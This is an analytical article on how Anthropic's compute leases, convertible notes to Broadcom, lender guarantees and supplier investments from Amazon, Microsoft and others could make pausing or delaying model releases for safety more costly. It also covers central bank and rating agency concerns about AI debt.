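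Anthropic can postpone some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion of the convertible notes described earlier. The notes normally pay 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune's reporting. Over five years, a dollar of postponed rent would grow to $1.84 at 13%, compared with $1.54 at 9%. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $1.18 of shares for each dollar of debt.

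This is the clearest case in which a financing contract could penalise caution. If Anthropic's revenue fell below the required level because it held back a model, it would owe more on the same chips. The penalty depends on how far its revenue is above that level, and a short delay may not come close to triggering it.

Press accounts of the prospectus describe no general right to resell unused capacity, though Weise and Tan report that Google agreed to rent computing power from a small company and sell some of it to OpenAI. Anthropic can still earn revenue from spare research chips by using them to serve Claude's customers, if there is enough demand.

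### Why fixed payments make delay harder

Fixed payments raise the revenue a firm needs to break even. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 81 cents of each dollar of revenue after partner fees and marketing, before paying for the compute that serves customers. The earlier estimate for its five largest compute deals was $103 billion a year on average after delivery. To cover that alone, Anthropic would need annual revenue of

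$103 billion / 0.81 = $127 billion

That is over 50% more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, and it leaves nothing for salaries. Without SpaceX, the other four deals cost about $66 billion a year and require revenue of about $81 billion, which is what Anthropic was earning in October. Anthropic could therefore go much longer without growth if it used its right to cancel the SpaceX contract, although it would also have less capacity to sell.

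Fixed compute payments make a pause more expensive because the firm loses revenue without being able to reduce its costs. Counting the whole compute bill as a cost of the pause would exaggerate the effect, since Anthropic owes Amazon the same amount whether or not it delays its next model. Suppose a firm earns 100, spends 60 on compute and 30 on everything else, and a delay reduces its revenue by 10. If it can cut compute in proportion, compute costs fall to 54 and profit falls from 10 to 6. If the compute payments are fixed, profit falls to zero, so the delay costs the firm two and a half times as much.

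Fixed compute contracts make some safety work cheaper, though. When customers don't use all the chips a developer has to pay for, safety researchers can use the spare ones at almost no extra cost. A developer in this position would be short of cash but have plenty of compute. It could run large automated experiments but might struggle to hire people to check the results, or to delay a release it needed for revenue.

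### Borrowing in late 2026

Lenders were still willing to finance AI chips in late 2026, but they wanted higher returns. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Blackstone and three banks announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which is repaid first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026).

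Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the leases, and the parent company guaranteed the rent. Broadcom added a guarantee for the senior lenders. If Anthropic defaults and the lenders sell the equipment for less than 72.5% of the remaining lease payments, Broadcom pays the difference. With $100 left to pay and a sale price of $60, Broadcom would owe $12.50. Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion, almost as much as all the senior debt. The senior lenders therefore depend more on Broadcom than on Anthropic, and have little reason to spend money investigating how Anthropic tests its models.

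The junior lenders have no such guarantee from Broadcom, so they depend more on the resale value of the chips. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders underestimate that value. On an earnings call in October, he compared AI chips with the aircraft of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying in May. Observer reported that a charter company has since received the first of three former Spirit planes. But fewer customers can use Broadcom's chips, which are Google-designed TPUs, than can use an old plane. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that the TPUs would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips.

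SpaceX announced a deal on the same day as Blackstone. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy Nvidia chips and other hardware and lease them to SpaceX, which expects to pay about $40 billion in principal. Sriram reported in *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* that each lease will last a little over five years and that the first should begin in the first half of 2027. SpaceX planned $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending for the fourth quarter, so the deal would cover only about three months of spending at that rate.

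SpaceX's bonds had been falling, and the cost of insuring its debt had just reached a record. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo* put this cost at 266 basis points, or $2.66 million a year to insure $100 million. That is more typical of a borrower with a "junk" rating, although the three largest agencies rated SpaceX investment grade. SpaceX said its AI equipment pays for itself in less than a year, but the high premium lenders asked for on a five-year lease suggests they did not fully believe this.

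Demand then improved, so on 20 November Apollo and Goldman Sachs increased the financing to about $44 billion. SpaceX's ability to pay depends partly on Anthropic, whose payments would reach $37 billion a year at the full rate. Anthropic could end those payments by mid-2027, soon after SpaceX starts paying rent on the new chips. SpaceX's earnings from rockets and satellite internet give its lenders some protection if that happens.

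Companies that mainly rent out AI computing, known as neoclouds, don't have that protection. Musk warned that they were finding it increasingly difficult to borrow, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with them. But if he is right, capacity that developers have ordered might never be built, which would slow capability work without anyone deciding to be cautious.

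### What central banks and rating agencies worry about

In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to raise money. In its next report, on 26 November, the bank said AI's financing needs could add to upward pressure on real interest rates worldwide, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025.

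The Bank of England put these companies' debts and commitments outside their balance sheets at more than $4 trillion. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Its main worry is that trouble will spread. A developer that cancels a data-centre lease could leave the owner unable to repay its bonds, and investors who lose money on those bonds may refuse to finance the next project. The damage had been limited, but Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reported that some private credit funds were already choosing their AI deals more carefully.

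Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest companies in technology, but similarly warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom supported several of these deals in a short time. Broadcom had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier Anthropic deal, so the two guarantees could total about $72 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that such guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system.

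The reported terms of these financings include no AI safety covenant, and the agencies' published comments on them concern guarantees and the resale value of chips. Lenders keep many agreements private, so a safety covenant could exist without outsiders knowing. The Bank of England discusses dangerous models as a cybersecurity threat to banks, separately from AI companies' debts. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation on testing models before and after their release.

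Lenders could use loan terms to encourage that kind of testing. Some loans already carry a lower interest rate if the borrower meets an environmental target, and a developer's rate could similarly fall if it passed an independent safety audit before each major release. A reduction of a quarter of a percentage point on $63 billion would save about $158 million a year, which is more than a fifth of the rough estimate for what Anthropic's safety teams spend on compute. But lenders would have to believe that the audit reduced their own losses, and a guarantee from Broadcom already makes those losses smaller.

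Credit ratings could also discourage caution. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A credit analyst could reasonably count that as a weakness if slower progress meant less revenue to pay rent. The analyst should give more weight to the risk of a ruinous accident, but missed sales are much easier to forecast.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

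A supplier that invests in a developer can profit both from the developer's orders and from a rise in the value of its shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. As with Amazon's investment, the money would cover only part of the order, in this case at most half.

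These investments give suppliers little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon has no votes, and Mint reports that it can't own more than 12% of the company or send an observer to board meetings. Suppliers have more influence through the terms on which they provide money and chips. Amazon's $15 billion of further financing comes in $5 billion instalments, which Anthropic receives as it takes on more compute. Mint reports that each instalment depends on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity, while Cape Fear Advisors describes the milestones as Amazon's deliveries. The second account is probably more reliable because it draws on Amazon's quarterly report.

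Google and AMD also link some of their funding to leases or to getting their equipment running. Anthropic can still use the chips for safety research under these arrangements. But a developer that wanted to grow more slowly would lose some of its funding along with the chips, and would have to replace it with money from investors who don't sell compute.

Suppliers can be important customers too. According to The New Republic, two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If that's right, SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, buys its models and competes with it. CNA reported that Anthropic told investors the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it could suffer if suppliers reduced its compute or raised the price.

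No public evidence shows that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has threatened to withhold compute to make Anthropic release a model or cut its safety work. Such a threat would probably stay private, and Anthropic might also avoid decisions it expected a supplier to dislike. Microsoft used its position at OpenAI in 2023 by offering jobs to staff, which helped Sam Altman return, though that dispute wasn't clearly about safety.

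Suppliers also have reasons not to press Anthropic too hard. Amazon would damage its own stake if it cut Anthropic off, and the minimum payments mean it still gets paid during a pause. SpaceX has less protection, because Anthropic could use a pause as an opportunity to cancel. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic is also starting to lease data-centre capacity through partners that don't compete with it. Both make it easier to replace any one supplier. But some of that independence comes from signing more long leases, which Anthropic will have to keep paying for even if it decides to slow down.
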